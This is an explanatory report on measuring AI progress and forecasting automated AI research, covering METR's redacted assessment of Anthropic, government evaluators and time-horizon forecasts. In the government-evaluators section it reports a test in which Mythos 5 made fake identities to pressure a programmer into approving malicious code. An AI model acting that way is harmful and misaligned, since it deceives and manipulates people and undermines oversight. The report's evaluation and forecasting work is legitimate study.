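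Chan considers three substitutes for benchmarks and finds problems with each. Uplift studies are hard to organise, and he mentions one on biological weapons that took months, which is too long to inform a decision about the newest model.

Anthropic's biology trials suggest that shorter studies are possible. In one, specialists with access to Opus 4.6 had three days to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 6.6 critical mistakes out of a possible 18, well above the 1.8 below which Anthropic wouldn't have ruled out the dangerous ability. The trial therefore still gave an upper bound on the model's ability when many automated tests didn't. But the group that used the older Opus 4.5 averaged fewer mistakes, 5.6, and had four days rather than three, so the trial is too rough to show whether one model is more dangerous than the next. Anthropic had also lowered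 its threshold from 4.5 mistakes to 1.8 after consulting experts, though both groups' averages were above 4.5.

Chan's next substitute is expert opinion. Outside forecasters may not know enough about a fast-moving field, and people outside a company have good reason to distrust its survey of its own employees. His last substitute is to give independent assessors confidential information and let them publish a summary. He thought such arrangements were still at an early stage, and they work only if the public trusts the assessors.

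Chan also points out that all these methods assume the models aren't yet dangerous. If that stops being true, an accurate measurement can't be reassuring, and people will have to decide what to do when AI improves faster than anyone can measure it, a question Chan doesn't claim to be able to answer.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

In late 2025, METR planned to assess whole companies as well as single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

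METR's assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, was the most ambitious so far. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

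METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability. Since October 2025, that version has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9.

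METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. By that guess, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. It also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Measuring a rate of progress therefore still requires good benchmarks.

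The results can be compared with what staff say about their own productivity. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress with no extra computing for experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for easy ideas running out, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

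The match is less impressive than it looks, because the same arithmetic would give anything from 2.6 to 25 across METR's range of 1.3 to 3. There are also reasons to doubt the staff's figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an earlier fourfold estimate to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast, and calls this very unlikely. In METR's spring 2026 survey, technical workers typically said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

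### Redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can't check the 80% figure, for example, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

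Public data are a poor substitute for data that include internal models. In Mowshowitz's view, including those models refutes the argument that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He observes that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a summary can leave out. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in that version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

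The difference matters because the policy's threshold is two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The published measurement can't settle the question because its 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes two.

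Anthropic says its redactions protect information that could speed up its competitors. This is a serious argument, since publishing a detailed account of how to make AI research twice as fast could be dangerous. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was an improvement on its spring review, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't.

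But the public still has to trust METR, which relies on companies for future access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. On the other hand, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so they probably weren't just finding what they were looking for. He suggests that the US Congress ask to see the full report and subpoena the company if necessary.

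### Government evaluators

Some government bodies already test models, but they often publish even less. Before Opus 4.6's release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week examining whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas in a national security context. Anthropic's card describes the exercise but gives no score. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency shares only general results and guidance with the company, which doesn't publish them.

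The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes more about overall trends. It tests what models can do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, how well they act on their own, and how hard it is to get past their safeguards. It grades cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a person would need. AISI reported that models succeeded at half of the apprentice-level tasks, and at that point the harder levels could still measure the upper limit of their ability. Grading tasks this way delays saturation, although AISI will eventually need harder tasks too.

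AISI's tests can also show what a model does with its abilities. Bot Mutiny reports that in one test, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. When a company can no longer show that its model can't cause harm, it has to argue that the model won't try or that safeguards will stop it, and results like this one weaken the first argument.

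## What the new measures did to forecasts

In 2021 forecasters mostly predicted benchmark scores, whereas many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 extended METR's time-horizon trend. Both kinds of forecast were more often too low than too high. A time horizon is easier to extrapolate than a percentage score, but the most consequential forecasts are about when AI will automate AI research, and nobody knows what time horizon that would require.

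### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first predictions with the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far into the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether models can correctly classify images altered to fool them.

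The forecasters hadn't expected MATH scores above 50% until June 2025, so models got there three years early. The comparison for 2022 was partly luck, though, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. Until then the best score had been about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high a day earlier.

Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate when they are near zero. Suppose scores follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and capability rises by one unit a year. A score of 7% will then rise to 17%, 36% and 60% over the next three years. Someone who has seen only the first few percentage points of progress will probably expect the next gains to be small as well.

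Forecasters who studied the benchmarks did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed on MMLU, with a median forecast of about 72.5% in July 2022 compared with GPT-4's score of 86.4%.

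By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores were often good. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on the computer-use test OSWorld, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where they were 20 points too low. The poor forecasts of 2021 don't show that scores are unpredictable. But a correct forecast of a FrontierMath score is little help in predicting when a model will be able to do a month of someone's work.

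### Forecasts of time horizons

METR's original study extrapolated its trend to tasks that take a month, or 167 working hours. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives 2027 to 2031 as the projected range for reaching that horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes in February 2025, so reaching one month would take another 7.4 doublings. Those would take a little over two years at the 104-day doubling time that METR first estimated for 2024, and more than four years at the long-run doubling time of seven months.

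The projection is still unresolved, but the seven-month trend has already proved too slow. On that trend, a 40-hour horizon would have arrived in spring 2028, but GPT-6 Astra had one by September 2026, about a year and a half early. Even if its true horizon were only 20 hours, that would be a year ahead of the trend.

METR's own staff also expected slower progress. Around the end of 2025, when the longest published horizon was under three hours, a METR researcher informally polled colleagues about the end of 2026. On average, the 12 who answered gave a 68% chance that the longest 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours. Ten answered a similar question about 32 hours and gave it a 29% chance. A horizon of 40 hours exceeds both thresholds. Even people who knew the measure well thought a horizon above 32 hours was unlikely, though one such result doesn't show that a 29% forecast was wrong.

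Those answers assumed that METR would publish a comparable figure. The staff thought this was about 60% likely because the suite had so few long tasks. METR did publish a figure, but only after adding tasks whose lengths are mostly estimates, so it is debatable how comparable the figure is.

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, before seeing any result for Claude Opus 4.6. She explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

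Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The November figure of about 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and well below her revised one. Measured in doublings, the January median was closer, at 0.7 below the result, while 100 hours is 1.3 above it. But both forecasts are for the end of December, and GPT-6 Astra was already available in September. One more doubling by then, at the recent pace, would give about 80 hours, much closer to the revised forecast. Uncertainty in the human times also makes the comparison harder. An error of a factor of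 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considers, would put GPT-6 Astra anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

Predictions made in words may be no easier to score. In January, Cotra also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she writes that she first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous.

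### AI 2027

The best-known forecast to use time horizons predicted faster progress than occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The forecast behind the scenario used 80% horizons and allowed for faster-than-exponential growth. In the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter read the scenario's faster-than-exponential line as giving an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached little more than an hour. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario had SWE-bench scores reaching 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%. The best score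 on SWE-bench Verified was still 80.9% in February 2026.

Few forecasters in this field have graded their own predictions as thoroughly as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026). In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At that rate, real progress would have been about four months behind the scenario after the first 15 months.

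### How far away is a one-month horizon?

If a model has a horizon of *h* hours and horizons double every *D* months, the time until a horizon of 167 hours is

$$\text{months} = D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{h}\right)$$

Going from 40 hours to a working month takes about 2.1 doublings, which is about 7 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months and 14 months at a doubling time of 7 months. Counting from September 2026, the date would be April or November 2027, both near the early end of METR's range. If the 40-hour figure is off by a factor of 2.3, the date shifts by four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

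The required success rate affects the forecast more than the choice of doubling time does. With the typical slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so GPT-6 Astra's would be about eight hours. A one-month horizon at 80% is then 4.4 doublings away, or 16 months at the faster pace and 31 at the slower one. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, which OpenAI's records of delegated work don't support.

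The gap between time horizons at different success rates can be much wider on other tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of more like hours or days on the same jobs. A forecast date for "month-long tasks" is therefore incomplete without a success rate and a kind of task.

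Forecasters also have to choose which models to include in the trend. The doubling times below are from METR's January 2026 update. The other columns project forward at those rates from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon ten months later | Time from 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours | 13 months |
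| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 hours | 9 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 58 hours | 6 months |

The result of about 40 hours falls between the predictions of the two faster trends. That is a point in favour of forecasting from recent models, although the trend since 2024 is based on the least data and predicted too fast an increase.

Whether growth is exponential or faster makes little difference to forecasts for the next year but a large difference after that. Two forecasters could agree on every measurement up to the end of 2027 and still make very different forecasts for 2029. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A one-month horizon would then arrive after 7.0 months, compared with 7.4 under steady doubling. After 36 months, steady doubling gives a horizon of about 20 working years, while the accelerating path gives an infinite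 one.

Cotra gives a reason to expect faster growth. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last, but teams routinely divide projects that would take one person a year. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others, and together they could complete projects of any size. Her colleague therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. A job that would take one person ten months but ten people one month would count as one month. Horizons measured by one person's time could then rise sharply while team-based horizons kept growing steadily.

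Cotra doubts that dividing up the work would solve everything, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no wider understanding might take two months. The MirrorCode results give her argument some support, although exact specifications make that work unusually easy to divide and check.

If Chan's forecast for mid-2027 is right, METR's current task suite may be too easy by then to confirm a one-month horizon.

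### From a horizon to automated research

Lifland, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later built a model that used time horizons to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model requires a figure for the time horizon such a system would have, and no measurement can provide it.

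AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years of work to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the forecasters' doubling time of four months. Together with faster measured progress, changes like this moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for alternatives to extrapolating time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagree about the extent to which growth will be faster than exponential. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They track uplift minus one, so an engineer who works three times as fast has a value of two. When that value doubles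 to four, the engineer works five times as fast.

Uplift is closer to what forecasters want to predict, but it is harder to measure than a time horizon. Most figures for uplift inside AI companies come from staff estimates, and METR's 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates.

### The November 2026 update

The group's next forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies mostly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group takes to imply that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. The update also puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although measured capabilities had been behind the scenario in July.

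All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A rerun of the older model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027.

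The range of methods provides less support than it seems to, because several rely on METR's finding or on Anthropic's own figures, and a mistake in those would affect many of the dates at once. The February date is the weakest, because it comes from the few runs of a model that had just failed badly, and Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on why it failed. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

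Other people shortened their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Naam argues that company records contradict such forecasts, and puts the horizons in *AI 2027* at more than 110 times those inside OpenAI and Google. nostalgebraist (2024) also questions whether AI-assisted research caused the speed-up at Anthropic. The objection appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread which began in 2024 and is still growing. Scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, began rising about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If AI-assisted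 research caused the later speed-up, it is odd that the frontier as a whole didn't speed up twice. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

The size of the change also depends on which models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. This is still a lasting speed-up, but a smaller one than METR's 1.9.

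New data from OpenAI count somewhat against the idea that each company gets only one speed-up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own codebase before any reasoning training. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Reasoning training can't directly explain this second speed-up. Larger training runs or more training on similar code might, so the speed-up isn't proof that AI did the research.

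Nostalgebraist's objection affects the longer-term forecast more than the date. The research-taste extrapolation still gives 2027 as long as the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence for runaway acceleration afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress.

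Even the earlier date requires abilities that the trends don't cover well. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Before that assessment, Redwood Research had put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. If Anthropic's speed-up was a one-off gain from reasoning models, progress in 2027 should continue at about the new rate, but if AI-assisted research is the cause, the rate should keep rising as the models improve.
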